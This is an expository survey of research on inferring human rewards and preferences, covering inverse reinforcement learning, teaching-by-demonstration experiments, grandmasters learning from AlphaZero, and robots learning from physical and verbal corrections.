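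According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments do not differ enough to remove the ambiguity if shaping the reward one way in one environment and another way in the other can produce the same new reward function. Environments that barely differ enough aren't much use either, because small errors in estimating the experts' behaviour then lead to large errors in the reward. The argument also requires the reward function to stay the same, but a person who takes route A to work and route B on a Sunday walk may want different things on the two trips.

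### Being wrong about how the expert chooses

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) emphasises that the learner's assumption about this is always somewhat wrong in practice. It therefore matters how much a small mistake can distort the inferred reward. The paper cites a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about behaviour sometimes led to large errors, and better assumptions reduced them.

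The learner can also be wrong about what the expert could choose from. Suppose route B has a locked door that the learner doesn't know about. The expert takes A five times because there is no other way, and the learner, using the three original explanations, becomes 86% sure that the expert likes orange. Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes of this kind in 2020 and found that they can be catastrophic in some cases, according to Skalse and Abate. Opening the door in front of the expert would help here. (An expert who takes A in order to teach the learner something would also break the Boltzmann rule.)

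A more systematic problem comes from how people treat delays. The standard theory uses exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so value falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 and enjoying the benefits gives 30, in three successive steps. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. When it is time to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

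Buying a membership and going home is worth −1, and going home straight away is worth 0. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships or made a mistake. In fact, the person wanted to exercise when they bought the membership.

Skalse and Abate prove that even when the learner assumes the right form of discounting, it generally can't infer enough from the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially to identify the best policy for them. The proof covers people who follow one of three extended versions of the Boltzmann rule. It doesn't rule out learning more from other evidence, such as the person's answer when asked whether they regret going home.

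### Separating aims from mistakes

The learner on the orange floor allowed for random slips but still assumed that the expert was trying to get more reward, not less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour. Very different combinations can produce it:

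| What the expert wants | How the expert plans |
|---|---|
| To cross orange tiles | Well |
| To avoid orange tiles | By always choosing the worst option |
| Nothing | By following a fixed list of what to do in every situation |
| To make exactly the moves on that list | By choosing the most rewarding move at each step |

Changing the floor doesn't separate these explanations. If the orange tile moves to route B, an expert who likes orange and plans well will switch to B, and so will one who wants to avoid orange but always chooses the worst option. The fixed list also includes this switch, though a simple habit of taking A would not produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

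When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour can generate it, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The combinations in the last two rows need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the aim and the planner also takes hardly any extra code, so explaining the behaviour by a liking for orange is about as simple as explaining it by a dislike.

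The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation had a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone presents the question differently. This makes the conjecture plausible, but even if it is false, simplicity still can't distinguish an aim from its opposite.

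Russell questioned whether the result matters in practice. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong replied in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that he had sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter at chess and failed. The context, including the $700,000 prize, makes that explanation absurd for Kasparov. Russell is right that people handle such cases easily, but they do so by knowing what prize money means to people, which can't be inferred from the chess moves alone.

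Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative assumptions", and Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply them because they have learned from so much human writing. He asked GPT-3, an early model, about a weak queen move by Kasparov. GPT-3's answer was that Kasparov wanted to win when the opponent was Deep Blue, but probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter when he was playing her. A commenter got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but not from the original, so the assumptions may have come partly from the people who gave the feedback.

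Under this reply, the argument still holds, but the missing information comes from somewhere else. This may work well for familiar situations, and later models are far more capable than GPT-3. For the orange floor, a language model could supply the reasonable assumption that adults rarely care about a tile's colour, which would make habit or chance more likely from the start. That is true of most adults, but this expert may be an exception.

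The learner could also study the expert's mistakes separately, on tasks where the aim is already known. For example, the learner could pay the expert for every orange tile they cross and watch how they plan. If the expert usually finds the best route on these floors, the learner has good reason to reject the idea that they always choose the worst route. This still assumes that the expert wants the money and plans in the same way when nobody is paying. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried learning about planning and rewards in separate steps.

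## Demonstrations chosen to teach

An expert who knows that someone is learning may choose a solution because of what it will show the learner, whereas the learner on the orange floor assumed that the expert chose a route as if nobody were watching. For example, a teacher who normally distributes might divide first when solving 3(x + 1) = 15 to show pupils that they can treat a bracket as one unit. A pupil who concluded that the teacher prefers to divide first would be wrong.

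### Doing, observing and showing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models teaching in three steps. The first step models a person who is only doing a task, not teaching it. This person follows the Boltzmann choice rule, usually choosing the most rewarding actions but sometimes less rewarding ones, so each course of action j has a probability P_doing(j | R) under each reward function R.

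An observer who sees j then applies Bayes' rule, as in ordinary IRL, to work out the probability of each reward function, P_observing(R | j).

Finally, a teacher who wants to convey R works out what the observer would conclude from each possible course of action, and favours those that would make the observer most confident in R:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α.

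The sum is over every course of action j′ the teacher could take. The number α sets how selective the teacher is. A teacher with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large α always chooses the most revealing option.

Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone teaching what "even number" means. If the teacher drew three even numbers at random from a finite list, and could draw the same one again, {2, 2, 2} would be exactly as likely as {2, 18, 202}. Both sets are correct, but a learner who saw only the first would probably think "even number" meant the number 2, so a helpful teacher chooses the second.

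The same reasoning can favour one of two equally short routes. The paper's appendix proves this for a small grid where one goal is up and to the left of the start and the other is up and to the right. Someone heading for the left goal is equally happy to go left or up first. Someone heading for the right goal sometimes ends up at the left one by mistake, usually after going up first, because that takes only one wrong move.

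| Route | Chance if heading left | Chance if heading right | Observer's belief in the left goal | Teacher of the left goal, α = 1 | Teacher of the left goal, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Up, then left | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Up, then right | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |
| Right, then up | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

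The first two routes both end at the left goal, but going left first makes the observer surer of that goal. A teacher with α = 1 barely favors going left first, while one with α = 10 does it about three times in four. The same person acting alone would take either route, so the routes themselves don't explain the preference.

### How people show a task

To find out whether people teach like this, Ho and colleagues had online participants move around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their routes, and knew the partner hadn't been told where the reward was.

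One goal was up and to the right, and another was in the lower right corner. Moving right first would fit either goal, so the model predicted that people teaching the upper goal would move up first. The researchers counted revealing routes like this one for two of the goals, with three trials for each. Among the 59 participants they analysed, those showing the task took the revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing it.

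People chose revealing routes even though they hardly needed to, since the partner could have learned the goal just by seeing where the route ended. On the way to the third goal, people who were showing the task also swerved more often, perhaps to make it clearer that they were aiming straight for that goal. The model hadn't predicted this swerving.

The second experiment used coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, and the yellow goal was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Half played only for points. The other half also played for points, but they knew that another person would watch their route before playing on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

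People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Safe tiles carried no penalty, so both groups won about the same number of points, and their routes were equally good by the game's correctness test.

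Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the tile values that make the observed moves most probable. Although the algorithm assumes that the person is only doing the task, its estimates were closer to the true values, on average, when it learned from people who were showing. A direct route may never touch an orange tile, which leaves open whether orange is safe, but a person who is showing may go out of their way to stand on one. That detour is evidence that orange is safe, even if the algorithm doesn't account for the person's intention to teach.

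The test may have made this easier because the researchers didn't let the algorithm give coloured tiles a positive value. Without that limit, it might have inferred that a person looping over orange tiles enjoyed them.

### When the best action is a poor demonstration

The participants could teach without getting a worse result, but sometimes a demonstrator should accept a worse result to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot are both scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The person's reward depends partly on what the robot does later, so the person has a reason to teach.

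In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot could infer only that θ is below a half, so it would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead made one of each, the pair would be worth 1.00. A robot that expected ordinary behaviour would take this as a sign of indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would therefore lose 0.02 in the demonstration but gain 4.1 from what the robot makes.

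The sacrifice of making one of each is worthwhile when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The person and the robot then make 51 paperclips and 51 staples together, which are worth 51 in total whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Someone acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

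Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects expert behaviour. They don't show how common such cases are. They also ran a simulation in which a program playing the person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect rewards alone. In one case they illustrate, a program that demonstrated expert behaviour went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A program that chose its demonstration to teach the robot visited both rewarding areas.

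Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots collected more reward after the teaching demonstrations. The teaching program used the robot's own method of interpreting demonstrations to choose them, and real people usually don't know that method. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve these games, which made it possible to study larger problems. The simulated person also taught in these problems, and the robot earned more reward for the person when it interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

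### Mistaking an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher

If people choose their demonstrations to teach, a learner who assumes so could infer more from them. The preschoolers who copied whole sequences from an adult acting as a teacher may have been making this assumption. But a learner often can't tell whether a demonstrator is teaching or just doing the task, and can mistake either one for the other. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse. They call people who just do the task "literal" and people who teach "pedagogic", and they label each robot by the kind of person it expects.

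In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

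Some invented payoffs show what this can cost. The robot can take a shortcut over the grass, which is worth 4 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, or go round for 0. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because a one-third chance of gaining 4 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot goes round. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
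|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1 | 2 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a real teacher. With a literal person, it gives up a good shortcut every time the person happens to take the pavement where grass is allowed. The literal robot misses some of the information a teacher provides, but it never mistakes an incidental choice for a deliberate lesson.

Milli and Dragan prove that the two mistakes always rank this way when the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

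1. With a pedagogic person, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because its behaviour is the best response to such a person.
2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching is meant to help that robot.
3. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its behaviour is the best response to such a person.

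Steps 2 and 3 together imply that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This is because teachers in step 2 of this model choose demonstrations that a literal learner will understand, so a learner who takes them literally still benefits. A literal person doesn't choose demonstrations to help a learner who expects teaching.

What a robot should assume also depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of them do. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both kinds of robot on the routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true.

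As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching, even though the pedagogic robot assumes that people are teaching. That difference could be due to chance.

Not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the people asked to show the task, while the literal model better described 89.7% of those asked to do it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so this explains only part of the result. Real people must also have differed from the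 model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

Milli and Dragan tried a model that allowed for people who mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. It predicted the routes much better, but it didn't improve the robot's guesses about the reward function either. They show with a small example that a model can predict actions better and still identify aims worse. In the example, one aim is twice as common as the other but the learner considers them equally likely, and the less accurate model happens to compensate for this mistake.

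### Robots choosing what to show people

The teacher can also be a machine. Someone who works near a delivery robot could learn from examples of its routes when it will go round an obstacle. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) choose examples that differ as much as possible from what the viewer would expect.

Their delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud. It first shows the viewer a map on which it takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, so the viewer learns that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps. But it might be far worse, so the viewer may now expect the robot to take even very long detours around mud. The robot therefore shows a second map, on which avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and goes straight through. The viewer can conclude that crossing mud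 is at least as bad as taking two extra steps but no worse than taking four.

The program tracks which reward functions the viewer could still believe in. To choose each example, it samples some of these, works out which route each would lead the viewer to expect on every available map, and picks the map on which the robot's real route would rule out the most reward functions. The usual IRL method compares the robot's route with routes that differ by one wrong move. These can include routes that no consistent view of the terrain would lead anyone to expect, such as one where the robot avoids a patch of mud and then walks through it on the way back.

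Lee and colleagues tested this with 216 online participants, who watched demonstrations in three games and then predicted the robot's route on new maps. The participants knew which features mattered but not how much, and abstract shapes replaced the mud so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

| Share of routes predicted correctly | Examples chosen to differ from expectations | Examples chosen by the usual method |
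|---|---|---|
| Easy maps | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Hard maps | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The new method helped on hard maps but hurt on easy ones, and made no clear difference overall. Participants also found it more mentally demanding. The poor result on easy maps came from one group, who scored 0.75 after seeing surprising examples that could involve all the features from the start. Those who saw surprising examples that introduced the features gradually scored 0.91, about the same as people taught by the usual method. Surprising examples may help only people who already know enough to see why they are surprising.

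*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) suggests that the earlier lessons moved on too quickly from the basic ideas. Its newer program tests viewers as it teaches and updates its model of what they believe. When someone predicts a route wrongly, the program shows them the correct one, gives another example aimed at the misunderstanding, and tests them again until they get it right. The study measured how much reward the robot would lose by following a participant's mistaken route instead of the best one. On average, this loss was 43% smaller than with a baseline.

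These programs assume that people learn by inferring rewards. Narayan (2025) looked for direct evidence of this in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* by having people explain their predictions. The 39 participants learned how two robots behaved. Some only predicted routes, some also explained their predictions, and some had to explain and correct a wrong route. The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly, either straight afterwards or when 30 of the participants returned a day or so later. The two groups who gave explanations improved slightly between the two tests and the other group got worse, but these differences could also be due to chance.

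The explanations are more informative. Narayan classified the 25 people who gave them by the kind of reason they used most often. Fifteen mainly discussed costs and rewards, like the participant who decided that a detour for a green tile was "not worth it". Only two mainly copied earlier examples. One of them wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." The rest mostly restated the task or described how confident or confused they were.

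People who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robots' routes best, both immediately and a day later, although one person whose explanations didn't fit any of the categories did about as well. This is what one would expect if the new maps separated understanding from copying. But the copying group had only two people, so the comparison is weak. People who are good at such puzzles may also be better at explaining them, and asking for explanations may have prompted some participants to think about rewards.

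### Grandmasters studying AlphaZero

The robots in these experiments had reward functions simple enough for the researchers to write down for the participants. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human, but nobody can easily state its reasons for a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top players could learn from its choices.

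AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves from a position. The researchers compared the sequence it chose with weaker ones it had explored, and looked for a pattern in its internal calculations that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the chosen sequence. They treated such a pattern as a possible concept, and collected other positions where the pattern distinguished AlphaZero's choice from the alternatives.

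The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating a concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. It improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also removed concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's games could. AlphaZero played only to win, so the researchers had to turn its moves into teaching examples.

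Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

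The total number of correct solutions rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One chess puzzle shows how hard it can be to see the reason for a move. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black could attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3 anyway. The detour looks pointless, but the pawn's move weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would have lost.

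The grandmasters had to work out the purpose of such moves themselves, because the researchers gave them AlphaZero's lines without naming or explaining the concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Because the final puzzles were new, players couldn't have improved just by memorising moves, but they could have learned to look for strange, quiet moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely.

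They describe no control group of human players. Grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines would show how much of the gain came from practice or from an easier second set. This matters because each concept had only about four puzzles before the study phase and four after. Another group could study AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions, as the weaker program did. If those players improved just as much, the original grandmasters had probably learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like rather than the particular ideas behind them.

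## People correcting a robot's acceptable movement

When someone corrects a robot, they change a movement the robot has already started, whereas AlphaZero chose its lines without regard to what the grandmasters would have played. The robot can therefore compare its own solution directly with the preferred one. For example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table by the quickest route, which passes over an open laptop. The movement is correct because the cup would arrive safely, but someone sitting nearby pushes the arm to one side, and the robot has to work out why.

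### Learning from an improvement

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a simple way to learn from such changes. In coactive learning, a system proposes something, the user responds with something better, and the system adjusts. For instance, if a search engine lists results A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the user would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C.

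The system scores each proposal by multiplying its features by a set of weights and adding up the results. It proposes whatever scores highest, and after a correction it applies this rule:

new weights = old weights + features of the corrected version − features of its own version.

Suppose the robot with the coffee has two features, speed and distance from the laptop, each between 0 and 1. It starts with weights of (1, 0), so only speed affects its choices. After the push, its weights become (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) − (0.9, 0.1) = (0.9, 0.5).

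| | Speed | Distance from laptop | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Corrected movement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.02 |

The robot now prefers the corrected movement because it has learned to keep its distance from the laptop. But because going round the laptop takes longer, the robot has also learned to value speed less, which the person may not have intended.

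The correction doesn't have to be the best possible movement. Suppose the person's true weights are (1, 1) and the best available movement has features (0.7, 0.9), for a score of 1.6. The robot's movement scores 1.0 and the corrected one 1.4, so the push achieved 0.4 of a possible improvement of 0.6, or two-thirds. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this fraction α. They call the shortfall of the robot's own movement, here 0.6, its regret, and prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most

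2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT).

Here ‖w\*‖ is the length of the person's true weight vector, and R is the maximum length of a feature vector. Each ξ is the amount by which one correction falls short of the fraction α, so the second term is zero when no correction falls short. If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1 and every correction achieves at least half the possible improvement, the average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000.

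The proof compares the length of the learned weight vector with how far it extends in the direction of w\*. The robot always proposes the movement that scores highest under its current weights, so a correction never scores higher under those weights. This limits the vector's length after T rounds to 2R√T. Each improvement moves the vector further in the direction of w\*. A vector can't extend further in any direction than its own length, so the improvements add up to at most 2R√T‖w\*‖. If each improvement is at least α times the regret in that round, total regret is at most that amount divided by α. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no other method can guarantee average regret that shrinks faster than 1/√T in general.

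The bound limits how much worse the robot's movements are for the person, but it doesn't limit how wrong the robot's weights are. Like the learner that copied route A on the orange floor, the robot could do well until something moved and then do badly.

The assumption that corrections are improvements seems reasonable, at least for web searches. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the Google results of 16 students who were answering questions, and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. According to human judges' assessments of the results, this improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%.

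In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied coactive learning to a robot handling groceries at a checkout. A user could click on a better movement in a ranked list, or take hold of the arm and shift one point on its path, for example to keep a knife away from some flowers. In tests on movements rated by an expert, the method's top choices averaged 0.89 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. A maximum-margin method that treated every correction as ideal averaged 0.45, because it accumulated contradictory examples. Five people then trained the real robot on ten tasks, using about five corrections and five and a half minutes per task.

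### Which part of a push was deliberate

When someone pushes them, many robots give way and then return to their original plan. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead had a robot arm learn from the push and change the rest of its movement. Their program spreads the push smoothly along the planned path to estimate the movement the person wanted, then applies a version of the coactive rule.

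In an experiment first published in 2017, ten people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. Each person tried a robot that learned from their corrections and one that returned to its plan after each push. They used less force and spent less time pushing with the robot that learned. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, and the other robot's at 1.7, but they didn't find it any more predictable.

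The reason for a push was easy to infer in this experiment because the robot had only one weight to adjust in each task. In a second experiment, first published in 2018, the robot could adjust two weights, one for the cup's angle and one for its height above the table. A person who pulls the cup down may tilt it by accident, and the coactive rule would treat both changes as deliberate.

Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that had changed most. In the laptop example, distance changed by 0.5 and speed by 0.1, so the weights would become (1, 0.5), with the weight on speed unchanged. This guess about the person's intention can be wrong. Someone who wanted to slow the arm down because the cup was full might also swing it well away from the laptop, and the robot would then update only the weight on distance.

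Twelve people tried both rules. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the robot's weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, this rule made the robot better at keeping the cup at the right angle but worse at learning how close to the table the cup should be. This may be because any push that tilted the cup more than it lowered it would have taught the robot nothing about height. On both tasks, the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction under this rule, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. However, the two rules required similar amounts of force and time. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

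People sometimes push a robot only to fix the effect of an earlier push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore presents a method that interprets a series of connected corrections together.

The moment someone steps in is also informative. A person who lets the arm pass close to the table's edge, and pushes it only as it nears the laptop, probably doesn't mind the edge. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, using 876 corrections from 120 people. They assumed that people preferred the corrected movement to the planned one, and that people thought the robot's behaviour had been getting worse before they stepped in. The first assumption was especially useful for inferring the person's goal, and the second for predicting when people would intervene. Combining the two assumptions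 worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections the program hadn't learned from.

### Reasons the robot has no feature for

The person may also care about something the robot doesn't represent. Suppose the robot represents only speed and distance from the laptop, and someone pushes the cup closer to the table so that it won't break if it falls. The push slows the arm slightly and leaves its distance from the laptop unchanged. The coactive rule would reduce the weight on speed, even though speed had nothing to do with why the person pushed.

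In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot estimate how well any of its possible weights could explain the push. They use the Boltzmann choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, but treat β, the inverse of the temperature T, as another unknown. A low β means no set of weights explains the person's behaviour well.

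Suppose the person could either push the arm or leave it alone, and pushing lowers the score by 0.1. The probability of a push is then e^(−0.1β) / (1 + e^(−0.1β)). This probability is highest when β is zero, so the push is evidence that β is low. This holds for any positive weight on speed. The robot can therefore treat the push as something its model doesn't explain well, and learn little from it.

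But if the robot also considered negative weights, it could explain the push as a preference for slow movement. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a robot with more possible explanations is more likely to find a wrong one that fits, and may need many more corrections to detect that no single explanation fits them all.

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it away until they are happy with the distance, then repeats this in other directions. The program learns a feature that decreases along each path. Each path provides a lot of information, since ten positions along it give 45 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. The robot then uses the original push to update the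 new feature's weight.

This method produced rewards that worked better in new situations than those learned from complete demonstrations, and it needed less human input. It relies on the person knowing what they were trying to correct, which is plausible for someone who has just pushed a robot's arm away from a laptop.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a robot with the right features can misjudge which one a person's correction was about. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They suggest replaying the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the arm's speed and posture stay the same, so they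 can't be what bothered the person. Moving the orange tile separated explanations in the same way, but here the person chooses what to move.

Ngui and colleagues tested this in a scene where a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the programs they tried could learn to ignore the cup from corrections to the arm, and all marked the area around both objects as one to avoid. When the examples showed the laptop moving instead, one program learned roughly the right area. Two others marked too large an area, and the earlier method of Bobu and colleagues failed to connect the problem with the laptop.

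The researchers made these examples themselves, so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would choose such informative edits. Moving the laptop also doesn't reveal why it mattered. The person may want to protect all electronic devices, or only a laptop that someone is using. In the researchers' virtual scene, users can also change objects' properties, so someone could swap a full cup for an empty one to show that they're worried about spills.

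### Asking for the reason

It may be easier for the robot to ask the person for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup past a laptop, at a different distance from it each time. The person may not care about the distance, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations look the same either way, so the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations.

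Twelve people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot named the feature, showed its current behaviour, or only asked for more demonstrations. On a scale from 0 for the worst available movement to 1 for the best, naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on average, while the other two requests made it worse by 0.016 and 0.018. These differences are statistically clear but small. The robot also gave more weight to the named feature when learning from the new demonstrations, so the wording of the request may not account for the whole benefit.

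The researchers had told all the participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, so none of them could treat that distance as unimportant. The experiment therefore shows that naming a feature helps people demonstrate it, but it does not show that the robot can distinguish people who don't care about a feature from people who aren't paying attention to it.

People can also explain a correction in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to interpret remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden that feature to cover all electronic devices, and drop an irrelevant feature such as distance from a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each remaining feature matters.

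In a simulated task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for a method that only added features and 0.83 for one that only removed them. Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX better than either alternative at understanding their intentions. But the researchers had assigned them sensible preferences, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense helps less with personal or surprising preferences. Someone who wants the cup kept away from a cheap plastic bowl because it was a gift would have to say so. FLEX also doesn't use words to judge how strong a preference is, so it would not infer a stronger preference from "stay even further away".

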